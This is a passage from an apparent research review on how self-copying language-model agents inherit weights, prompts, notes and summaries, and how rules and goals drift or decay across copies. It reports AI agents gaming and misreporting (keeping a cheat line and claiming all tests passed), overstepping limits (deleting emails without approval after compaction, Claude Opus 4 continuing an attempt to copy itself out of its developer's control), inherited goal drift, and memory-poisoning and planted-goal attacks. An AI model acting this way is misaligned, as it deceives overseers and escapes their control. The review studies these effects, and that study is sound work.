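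In the twelve populations that survived at the highest mutation rate, every offspring unexpectedly had the same weights as its parent for 20 generations. Nearly every model that could reproduce had the same two-character change in its text, which switched off the mutation step but left the copying step working. A model with this change passes on its weights without new damage, so its descendants take over. The change arose separately in all twelve populations, which began from the same ancestor, much as mutations repeatedly damaged the same gene in the amoeba lines.

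Hintze then tried to prevent this by assigning zero fitness to every offspring identical to its parent. All 80 further populations, 20 at each rate, died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents. At the lowest rate, the rule would have disqualified about 97 of every 100 offspring.

Biologists expect selection to push mutation rates down, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In organisms, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the rate above zero. A computer can copy a file perfectly using very few resources, so mutation rates in language models could fall to zero. Hintze concludes that evolution among them may limit itself, a possibility that matters most for agents that copy themselves outside human control.

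### Offspring trained from a short text

In the third mode, the parent passes on much less information. It writes out a text of a few thousand characters, which includes the training instructions, and a new network with none of the parent's weights trains on that text until it can write the text itself. The offspring has no access to its parent's model file or to a stored original of the text. Each parent reproduces the text from its own weights, one character at a time, with some chance of error at each character. These errors are the mutations.

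Hintze first followed a text of 1,791 characters for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. Each of the other 17 had an error that stopped it from reproducing, so these errors were purged from the lineage. Nearly any change was fatal because almost every character belonged to a working program. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the program ignores. One offspring had a harmless error in its comments. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

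To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which made exact copies only about 5.5 per cent of the time. Every model had the same amount of computing, and whatever its own training didn't use went to producing offspring, so models that trained with less computing and copied accurately left the most descendants. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations, one that made the network slightly wider and one that made it learn faster. All 88 models that could reproduce in the last generation had inherited both.

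This was a single population, and it came close to dying out. In generations one to three, only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce, so another run might have died out at that point. The improvement was also in copying accuracy, which left less variation for selection to use later. The frozen populations had gone further in the same direction.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they reproduced. One mutant was extremely quick because it barely trained its network. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population went extinct in generation 18. The bookshop owner who copies whichever agent fills the most orders runs a similar risk.

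### Selected and unselected content

Hintze next added other content to the text alongside the instructions for copying. One ancestor contained a shortened version of an Ambrose Bierce story, another contained 100 facts, and a third contained a table of moves for the block game. Following whole populations for hundreds of generations would have cost too much, so Hintze followed a single lineage from each ancestor. At every step, one offspring replaced its parent, even if all the offspring were worse.

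In the lineages with the story and the facts, selection favoured accurate, efficient copying regardless of the added content. Over 300 steps the story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. Two deletions cut it from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Selection for efficiency probably favoured these deletions, because a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy. The resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold in the same lineage.

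After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines had changed. The models could still answer 84 of the questions, because most of the changes affected the wording of a question and not its answer. Hintze had needed extra training to make the models answer questions, because a model trained only to write out the text reproduced all 100 lines but could not answer any of the questions. If lines change at a constant rate, this is about 0.1 per cent per line per step, and half the lines would have changed by about step 700.

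The table of moves has 64 letters, one for each combination of what the player sees and what it remembers. Here selection acted only on the game score. Hintze also made the table vary much more than the rest of the text, with about four letters changing in each offspring. The lineage started at 47.5 per cent, no better than a random table. Within eight steps it beat 77.5 per cent, the best score possible without memory, and it reached a perfect score at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one processor. The table improved about as fast when Hintze applied the same selection to it alone and used an ordinary program to make the mutations, so reproduction through a language model did not noticeably slow adaptation.

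Even in this lineage, parts of the text that did not affect the score decayed. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy. A mutation at step 97 damaged the mechanism that varies the table, so it could no longer write three of its twelve letters. The lineage still reached the perfect score ten steps later, but adapting to a new game that needed those letters would have been harder.

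The models with mutated weights played the same game and stalled below 60 per cent. Hintze attributes the difference to the successful lineage varying its table while leaving the copying instructions mostly alone, whereas random changes to the weights affected both. Selection also differed, since at each step the successful lineage tried the best-scoring of 20 offspring first, while the populations with mutated weights drew parents at random in proportion to fitness. Nobody has compared the two channels under matched conditions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the narrower channel.

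### Teaching a new model

Hintze's tiny models encode almost nothing beyond their own text, but a useful language model encodes far more than a short text can hold. Hintze therefore tested teaching with Qwen3-0.6B as the parent, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A new network of the same design, starting from random weights, trained to match the parent's predictions on text the parent had generated. At regular intervals the training returned to a short text like those in the earlier experiments.

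The offspring inherited the short text almost exactly. Once it had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the texts it wrote worked and many were perfect copies. It inherited much less of the parent's knowledge. Hintze found that after 2 billion tokens, the offspring had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. The two parts of the inheritance therefore had very different values of b, probably because the training repeated the text many times but only sampled the parent's knowledge.

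Teaching also shows that file size can be a misleading measure of how much a parent passes on. At roughly two bytes a token, 2 billion tokens come to about 4 GB of text. The parent's weights take up about 1.2 GB at two bytes each, so copying them would have passed on everything the model had learned with less than a third of the data.

The offspring kept more of the facts its parent was surest of, and it agreed with its parent most on text resembling the parent's own samples. Information the parent seldom writes unprompted is usually lost. More samples might not prevent these losses, since the best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin. However, a straight line fits the data equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain.

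Hintze measured only one generation of offspring and expects further losses in each later one. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, the grandchildren would have a ninth of the original margin. Repeating the experiment over many generations would be slow. Training one offspring on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a data-centre processor, and training a population of 100 on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

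Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write a working text of this kind, so Hintze had to fine-tune it to produce one. When Hintze asked nine leading models to write such a text, five succeeded, and the smallest of those had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. So the models small enough to make reproduction by teaching practical can't currently write the text themselves.

An agent started fresh runs on an exact copy of its parent's weights, so it keeps all the knowledge stored in them. If the parent passes on little information, the new agent loses only what the parent learned while running.

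### Why a narrow channel can still decay

In the text-based lineages, offspring never received the parent's weights, but the text they received still decayed. An error in the text remained until another error overwrote it or selection removed the lineages that had it. The 1,791-character program stayed free of errors because errors in it were fatal, whereas an error in the story or the facts did little or no harm to its carriers.

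Suppose each bookshop agent rewrites the seed prompt for its successor. If the line about asking before orders above £500 becomes garbled, the owner will probably notice within a month and stop copying that agent. Another line tells the agent to cancel all standing orders if the wholesaler goes bankrupt. The wholesaler may stay in business for decades, and during that time an agent with a corrupted version of this line would behave the same as one with the correct version. If lines like this changed at the rate of Hintze's facts, about a quarter would be different after 300 rewrites. Cutting the prompt from 500 tokens to 100 would leave fewer lines to go wrong, but each remaining line would be as likely to be corrupted as before.

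Rules about rare emergencies, including many safety rules, are the most likely to decay in this way. Where new agents don't start from a stored original, testing can put such a line under selection. An owner who ran each new agent through a mock bankruptcy and copied only those that cancelled the orders would be treating the line as Hintze treated the table of moves.

The rate itself shouldn't carry over to agents. Hintze's models had at most about 1.2 million parameters in these experiments and picked each character partly at random, while an agent can copy a file without error. An agent that rewrites its prompt is more likely to rephrase or drop a line than to misspell it, and a fluent mistake is harder to spot than a misspelling like "answe".

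### Exact weights with changing text

Hintze did not test the last way of reproducing, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on text that it inherits and alters. This would suit large models better than teaching would, since the copy starts with everything its parent learned. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", after the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquire, and doubts that it would count as Darwinian evolution. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own training data and populations of models with merged and mutated weights. Hintze knows of no system in which the training text itself is inherited, varied and selected.

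Full-state copies of agents do something similar without fine-tuning, because they inherit notes along with the weights. Hintze's comparison leaves this case out, and the conclusion that exact copies of the weights can't evolve does not apply to full-state copies.

The process would also continue without mutation. In Hintze's models, all heritable variation arises during copying, so perfect copying removes it. An agent, by contrast, adds notes between copies, and a perfect copy includes them all, even "owner happy with large orders, no need to ask." How much that note changes the copy's behaviour depends on how a language model responds to a history it did not produce.

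## Experiments in which a model continues another's history

A full-state copy starts with two guides to its behaviour, the seed prompt and a long record of what its parent did, and these may conflict. The one-equation model assumed that a copy with the whole record inherits all of its parent's drift. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in nearly this position, usually to study reliability rather than copying. Their results suggest that how much drift is inherited depends heavily on which model reads the record. Other experiments pass on only a summary, as a partial handover would, and the main problem in those is what the summary omits.

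### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure how far an agent strays from its instructions. A language model plays the portfolio manager of a fictional fund called Apex Capital. Each step is one quarter, in which the model receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and can look up each company's carbon emissions. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the conversation, serves as a seed prompt and tells the model to maximise profits or, in other runs, to minimise emissions. The two goals call for different stocks. The simulation also sends messages that favour the other goal without ordering the model to change. For instance, a manager told to maximise profits reads emails about contaminated groundwater.

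Arike and colleagues saw some drift in all four models they tested, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. To find the cause, they studied runs in which the model pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its main one. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense sentences, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. So length alone explains little of the drift. A tendency to continue the pattern of earlier replies probably explains more, although most of the correlations supporting this second explanation were not statistically significant.

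They also had their steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their least steady, GPT-4o mini, continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's record, which it never did when continuing its own. A large gap between the two models remained, and again most of the differences weren't significant.

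### Clean starts and takeovers

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave the task to newer models and scored each quarter as follows:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If the manager has invested everything, the score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, from 0 for perfect adherence to 1 for complete drift. Such a manager with 40 per cent in the wrong stocks scores 0.4. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so a manager that strays and then corrects itself can return to zero.

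In the clean run, which corresponds to a fresh start, each model began with only a prompt telling it to maximise profits, then managed the fund for 30 quarters under pressure to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, but all the newer models showed about zero drift.

For the takeover, Menon and colleagues picked one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, gave the complete record to each newer model and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters, still under instructions to maximise profits. This is close to a full-state copy, since the newer model gets the parent's whole history and portfolio, but it runs on different weights.

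The table gives the results, along with those of two further tests. "Reasoning" marks versions that write out their thinking at length before acting.

| Model | Takes over the drifted fund | New prompt, own old history | Takes over a drifted hospital queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Stays on goal | Switches | Recovers |
| GPT-5-mini | Stays on goal | Switches | Recovers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches | Recovers |
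| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Names the right goal, pursues it poorly | Switches | Recovers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reliably on goal | Keeps the old goal | Recovers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Names the right goal, pursues it poorly | Mostly switches | Recovers |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Some drift remains |

In the one-equation model, μ was about zero for every newer model, so any drift they showed after the takeover came from the history. GPT-5.1 received the full history, the widest possible bottleneck, but inherited almost none of the drift, so its b was near zero. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over, which corresponds to a b above 1. The simulation may have contributed to this, because it returns praise for a manager's change of direction once the manager has drifted. A copy that inherits drift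 may therefore also receive more encouragement than one that doesn't.

All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini run. Most models varied a good deal across their ten repetitions, but with only one starting run, the experiment can't show whether slight drift in a history leads to slight drift in the model that inherits it.

A copy can inherit its predecessor's holdings as well as its habits. In another version of the task, GPT-4o-mini first had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then return to maximising profits. It carried on for ten quarters after the switch was due, and then a newer model took over. After the 32-quarter version, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put each new budget into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as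 drift because their prompt told managers to reallocate old investments too.

A manager's score can depend mostly on the holdings it inherited. Suppose a manager inherits thirty equal budgets' worth of the wrong stocks, invests the next ten budgets perfectly and sells nothing. If prices don't change, thirty of its forty budgets are still in the wrong stocks, so it scores 30/40, or 0.75, even though all its own purchases were correct. In the bookshop example, the equivalent is a new agent that asks before placing each large order of its own but lets its parent's half-completed order go through.

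### A new prompt with an old history

Menon and colleagues also changed the seed and kept the state. A model managed the fund for 15 quarters under a prompt to maximise profits. They then changed the prompt's goal to minimising emissions, left the record as it was and ran ten more quarters without announcing the change. This time the record was the model's own, which they suspected a model might follow more closely than another's. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten quarters. Hardly any runs fell between the two goals.

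Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new mandate immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did too. In one run, it compared its holdings with the prompt, wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate, and began selling every high-emission stock. Selling was correct under the new mandate, but the model was wrong about its earlier behaviour, which took place under a different one.

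The test was slightly biased against the prompt, because the incoming messages always opposed the goal it currently set. In the last ten quarters, the history and the messages both favoured profits, and only the prompt favoured low emissions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning is puzzling because it adopted another model's drift but dropped its own old goal as soon as the prompt changed. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that it continued the pattern of behavior in whichever record it was given. GPT-4o-mini's record shows a manager justifying departures from its instructions, and Gemini's own record shows a manager obeying them. Continuing its own record would therefore mean following the new prompt, while continuing GPT-4o-mini's would mean still buying the fastest-growing stocks.

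Testing whether a model follows its prompt over a user's contrary message doesn't predict which models resist an inherited history. Menon and colleagues put such a message directly after the prompt, with no history. Both GPT-5 models followed the prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet they had switched goals without trouble. So an owner who checks that a new agent puts its prompt above a customer's contrary request learns little about how it will treat three months of inherited notes.

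For some models, the wording of the seed can determine whether they stay on goal after the takeover. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence telling managers that old investments counted as part of the budget. GPT-5-mini stayed on goal with this sentence but strayed without it, while the other models changed little.

### Triage queues and inherited cheating

The effect was weaker in a second setting, where the model orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions are to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of condition, while pressure, including reports of deaths, pushes it to put the sickest first. Drift here therefore means moving towards what most people would think right. The score is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When newer models took over a queue from a drifted GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept noticeable drift.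 When the takeover followed a change of goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did too.

Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than running a portfolio, and that the shorter record or the models' own values may also matter. Another reason may be that a queue carries over less state than a portfolio of old purchases, because patients leave at most steps and the model can reorder the rest freely. Menon and colleagues ran only five repetitions of each triage experiment.

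Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models, including the leading ones of autumn 2026, on sessions that a weaker model had already spoiled by cheating on a test, endorsing misconduct or writing a false record. The new model inherited the messages and files. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims. The five leading models passed 97 per cent of the tasks when they started the work themselves and 81 per cent when they took it over. Their takeover scores ranged from 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

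The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding tasks they took over from an earlier model. In 44 of those failures, the final code still contained the earlier model's cheat, even though the new model had often seen it. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the test fail. When the earlier model had edited the test, Opus restored the original and Astra kept the edited version.

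A list of what the earlier model had changed helped much more with one kind of cheat, an edited test, than with another, a special-case line. With the list, the edited test survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, and the special-case line survived in 16 of 24 instead of 22. This fits the idea that models miss an edited test because they don't know it was changed, but keep a special-case line for some other reason. The fall from 97 to 81 per cent doesn't measure inheritance alone, because auditing someone else's work is an extra task.

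In a real full-state copy, the parent and offspring have the same weights, and the history is in a style the offspring would have produced. A model may react differently to a history written by another model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses tests that plant a record of wrongdoing in a model's context to see whether it continues or confesses. The paper points out that a misaligned model could pass such a test if it could tell planted records from its own and confessed only to the planted ones. It also cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4, once it believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control, would generally continue. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to a past instance of itself. If models trust their own past more than another model's, experiments in which one model takes over another's history understate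 how much a true copy inherits.

### Summaries as partial handovers

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context. Most agent programs then ask the model to summarise its work so far, discard the history and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The summary works like a partial handover, although no second agent is involved, and some developers describe it that way. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) asks for a "handoff summary for another agent" that will resume the task.

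In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether rules survived repeated summarisation. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Three rules prohibited copying the original, prohibited using the internet and required an original implementation. The agents read the rules once, at the start, and each summary replaced everything before it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for each summary were to include constraints that should persist. Because each summary drew on the previous one, an omitted rule could seldom be recovered.

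If every rule had the same chance of surviving every summary, an average loss of 0.92 of the three rules at the first summary would grow to about 2.9 by the tenth. The actual loss was much smaller because the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73. The models also compacted different numbers of times, so some of the rise in average loss may come from changes in which models were included in the average.

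Task scores barely moved for the two models with the longest contexts, however often they compacted their context, because the agents could reread their own files. An owner who looked only at the finished work wouldn't notice that the rules had been lost. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so losing the rules didn't start it. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

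In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept only 17 per cent of the constraints users had set on how a task should proceed, compared with 81 per cent of all instructions in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. Differences in conditions explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open models and stated each constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of conversation, often stitched together from separate exchanges. With 10,000 tokens of agent history, retention reached about 90 per cent.

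They also tested whether the loss changed what an agent did. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13, so a restated rule works less well than one the agent has followed all along.

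Whether an agent keeps to a rule can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the one that inherits it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on requests that broke a rule they had read earlier. No model broke the rule when it had the full history, but after the history was compacted once, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs. A follow-up paired each of three summary writers with each of three inheriting agents. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke a rule, with 15 runs for each pairing.

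| Summary written by | DeepSeek inherits | GLM inherits | Claude inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the writer of the summary drives the failure, and the low figures in GLM's row support this. The inheriting agent also matters, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 33 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on which agent inherited them. In Menon and colleagues' takeovers, by contrast, the same history led different models to behave in opposite ways. This is probably because the trading models always had the prompt in front of them and could obey it or not, whereas an agent can't obey a rule that its summary omits.

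Chen's results also distinguish between rules held in the weights and rules held only in the text. After compaction, violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose from 0 to 50 per cent. Violations of norms instilled in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. Every copy inherits these trained norms, even one started fresh. The bookshop's rule about orders above £500 is company-specific and therefore vulnerable.

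The remedy takes few extra tokens. Chen measured no increase in violations when the rule stood in a system prompt that compaction left unchanged. Reinserting the rule after each summary, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model keep a separate list of the user's constraints, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them. The prompt in *RECAP* likewise keeps the original task beside the summary. A handover that combines a stored seed prompt with a summary of the parent's work therefore avoids the most common loss.

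### Instructions that outlive their replacements

A summary can also keep too much. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned coding, maths and other tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, revises and withdraws instructions before asking for the result. They then gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, the same 125 tasks in several forms.

| What the model received | Mean score |
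|---|---|
| Only the final instructions, in one message | 0.778 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation after compaction in two phases | 0.392 |
| The whole conversation and an exact statement of the current instructions | 0.549 |

Summarizing the history barely helped. Zhang and colleagues explain that a compressed history can contain both an old instruction and its replacement, so the model still has to work out which one applies. It can also keep conclusions that followed from a withdrawn instruction, because nothing marks them as out of date. If the bookshop's owner once told the agent to use a single wholesaler and later dropped the rule, a note that certain books "can't be had" may remain, even though it was true only because of that rule.

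The last row of the table again compares a seed with inherited state. Even with a perfect statement of what the user now wanted, the model that inherited the old conversation scored far below the one that had never seen it. Length wasn't the main cause, since the model scored 0.734 on a conversation with as many turns in which the user never changed their mind. A program that kept a list of current instructions and removed conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones scored 0.467, but a plain recap with the same computing budget did about as well.

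This comes closest to comparing all three kinds of copy. The single message resembles a fresh start, the whole conversation resembles a full-state copy, and the summaries resemble a partial handover. But the experimenters used the answer key to write an ideal seed prompt for the fresh start. To write such a prompt, a shop owner would have to know exactly which of three months of instructions still held. The tasks also didn't depend on anything useful the parent had learned, so the full history could only hurt performance.

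Even a short handover can be unsafe. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) showed that a note from an agent with a planted goal could lead an otherwise fresh successor to act on that goal, and that such goals could persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

### Messages passed along a chain

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran each chain 100 times. Each call started fresh, received only the previous message and had to pass the important parts to the next agent.

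One text was a 195-word news article about a library renovation, with 26 marked items of information. On average, 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at around 50 words. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money usually did. Quotations, durations and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few steps. In a chain like this, a note such as "owner approved large orders this week, probably because of Christmas" would soon lose "this week" and "probably", leaving something close to the note that caused the trouble.

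Another study in the same paper started from ten versions of one text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. After 100 steps they had all moved to nearly the same moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance between versions had fallen by 98.5 per cent, leaving little for selection to act on. If the versions converged at a constant rate, each step preserved about 98 per cent of the difference between two texts (b = 0.98), which was low enough to erase most of that difference over 100 generations. The model's own tendencies determined the level they settled at, so this is a case of recurrence.

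*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up in a similar way when models repeatedly translated a text. Chains with more languages or more models often distorted the text more. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

These chains are the only experiments here that run for many generations, and their agents only relay text. The agents don't work between handovers, learn anything or fail at a task, and each message has exactly one successor.

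### All three kinds of copy in one experiment

None of these experiments follows all three kinds of copy over several generations, and none lets some copies leave more offspring than others.

An experimenter could run the missing test in the trading simulation. They might start twenty managers from the same weights and prompt, run them for 30 quarters, and copy the better half in each of three ways: from the prompt alone, with the full record, and with a summary the parent writes. Ten generations would be enough to tell a b of 0.9 from a b of 1. Each copy would also need a neutral portfolio in half of the runs, so that inherited holdings aren't mistaken for inherited habits. The parents should differ in how far they have drifted. The newer models hardly drift from a clean start, so they would need stronger pressure or much longer runs to develop drift that copies could inherit.

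How the owner defines "better" would matter as much as the kind of copy. If the prompt says to maximise profits, copying the most profitable managers also removes those that have drifted towards green stocks. If the prompt says to minimise emissions but the owner still looks at returns first, copying the most profitable managers favours those that have drifted furthest from that goal, and copying their full record is then the most effective way to pass on their habits.

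## What deployed agents pass on

Widely used products already make all three kinds of copy, and their companies document what each copy receives, sometimes including the number of characters. OpenClaw is popular, and its files are the easiest to inspect. Li and colleagues report that it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by late April 2026. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, so the number of running agents is uncertain.

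### OpenClaw's startup files

OpenClaw begins each session with an empty context and rebuilds the agent from text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. *Agent workspace* lists the files that load at the start of a session. Besides SOUL.md, these include operating instructions in AGENTS.md, the owner's preferences in USER.md and, in private sessions only, MEMORY.md. After a reset, the agent also receives its dated notes from that day and the day before.

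By default, OpenClaw loads at most 20,000 characters of any one startup file and 60,000 characters in total, or roughly 15,000 tokens. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the whole file stays on disk, but OpenClaw loads only a shortened version into the model's context. The bookshop agent's history had reached 100,000 tokens, so its next session would start with far less context than its last one ended with.

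A new session therefore starts with only part of the earlier state, but the agent can retrieve more of it. Older notes stay on the disk, and the agent can search them by meaning or keyword. If the owner turns on indexing of past sessions, the agent can search old conversations too. A note that doesn't load at startup is less likely to affect the next session, because the model has to look for it.

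An OpenClaw agent also accumulates data outside its workspace, the folder that holds these files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images. Outside the workspace they found access keys for the model provider, logins for messaging services, full transcripts with every tool call, and the list of scheduled tasks. Deleting a session renamed its transcript but did not erase it.

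An owner who copies everything makes a nearly full-state copy, and both agents would then carry out the scheduled tasks. Copying only the workspace passes on identity and notes but no logins. OpenClaw recommends this narrower copy, advising owners to back up the workspace in a private repository, keep credentials out of it, and treat past sessions as optional when moving to a new machine.

### A seed that the agent can edit

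OpenClaw invites the agent to change its own seed prompt. A new agent's identity file starts from the *SOUL.md template*, which ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update it. The template also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change.

In the one-equation model, old drift fades whenever b is below 1, but an edit to SOUL.md persists because every later session loads the whole file.

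Suppose the bookshop agent's threshold for asking starts at £500 and drifts upwards by £200 in each session. If each new session inherited 5 per cent of the accumulated drift, the threshold would settle at about £711. If the agent instead wrote 5 per cent of each session's new drift, or £10, permanently into SOUL.md, the threshold in the file would be £1,500 after 100 sessions, and the next session would end at £1,700. These figures are invented, but with any permanent share above zero, the threshold keeps rising without limit until somebody changes the file back, though more slowly than with full-state copies.

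Nobody seems to have measured how often agents rewrite SOUL.md, but Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the group's deployed agents change their surroundings by installing tools they need, fixing bugs and documenting what they learn. Gruber and Hilgert's classification of evidence groups SOUL.md with the agent's "DNA", which they describe as predominantly static, and separates it from memory that builds up at runtime. The template makes that boundary hard to rely on. The backup repository keeps earlier versions, so the owner can compare the current file with the first.

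### How notes reach long-term memory

Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to that day's notes. A background process called dreaming, which is on by default, later scores the accumulated notes and promotes some of them to MEMORY.md. A note qualifies only if it scores high enough and the agent has looked it up often enough and through sufficiently varied searches. OpenClaw promotes only material from the owner or the agent, and excludes anything it has recorded as untrusted.

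This amounts to selection among the notes inside one agent, and it favours notes that the agent looks up. It would favour "Owner happy with large orders, no need to ask", because the agent would have reason to consult that note before every big purchase, in searches about many different books. The note would also pass the check on origin, because the agent wrote it about something its owner did, but that check does not test whether the note is still true.

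OpenClaw's advice on writing notes would have helped more. For anything that involves approval or a temporary arrangement, it recommends recording who gave permission, when it applies and when it expires. A note reading "owner approved eleven orders for Christmas stock, ask again from January" would carry the conditions of the approval into the next session. Those conditions could still be lost later, since durations were among the first details to disappear from the relayed messages in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study. OpenClaw warns that memory doesn't enforce policy and directs owners to its approval settings for firm limits.

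### Misleading entries that last

A very small share of bad entries can change what an agent does. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted misleading entries in the memories or knowledge bases of agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. The entries made up less than 0.1 per cent of the stored material. On average the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1 per cent or less.

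Because the bad entry has little effect on ordinary tasks, an owner who chooses agents by their everyday work would see nothing wrong, and selection against it would be close to zero. The entry would persist wherever somebody copied the memory, without benefiting the agent, much as virus-like sequences survive in mammalian genomes. Das and colleagues' planted goals persisted in a similar way.

Errors can also build up without an attacker. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to give an answer very similar to the stored answer. If that answer was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and save it again. Selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with letting the memory grow unchecked.

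Notes in an agent's memory seldom multiply the way mutant cells do in a group. But an agent that stores its own past answers as examples can repeat a mistake from them in new answers, which it then stores too. As these copies build up, a handover that samples the memory at random is more likely to include the mistake.

Add-ons can persist in the same way. OpenClaw agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions from a public marketplace. An installed skill stays in the workspace between sessions and is included in any later copy of the workspace. Li and colleagues report that an early audit by the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12 per cent, and that the total later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. The audit counted skills on offer, not agents that had installed them.

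### Subagents and forks

Agents face a similar choice between narrow and wide inheritance when they hand work to a helper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both. An ordinary subagent starts with a clean context, without the parent's conversation, the files the parent has read or the main conversation's automatic memory. It receives its own system prompt, a task message from the parent, and usually the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions. Two built-in subagents, for searching and planning, skip those files to keep research fast and cheap. A rule in CLAUDE.md may therefore not reach them unless the parent's message repeats it, much as a summary can omit a rule.

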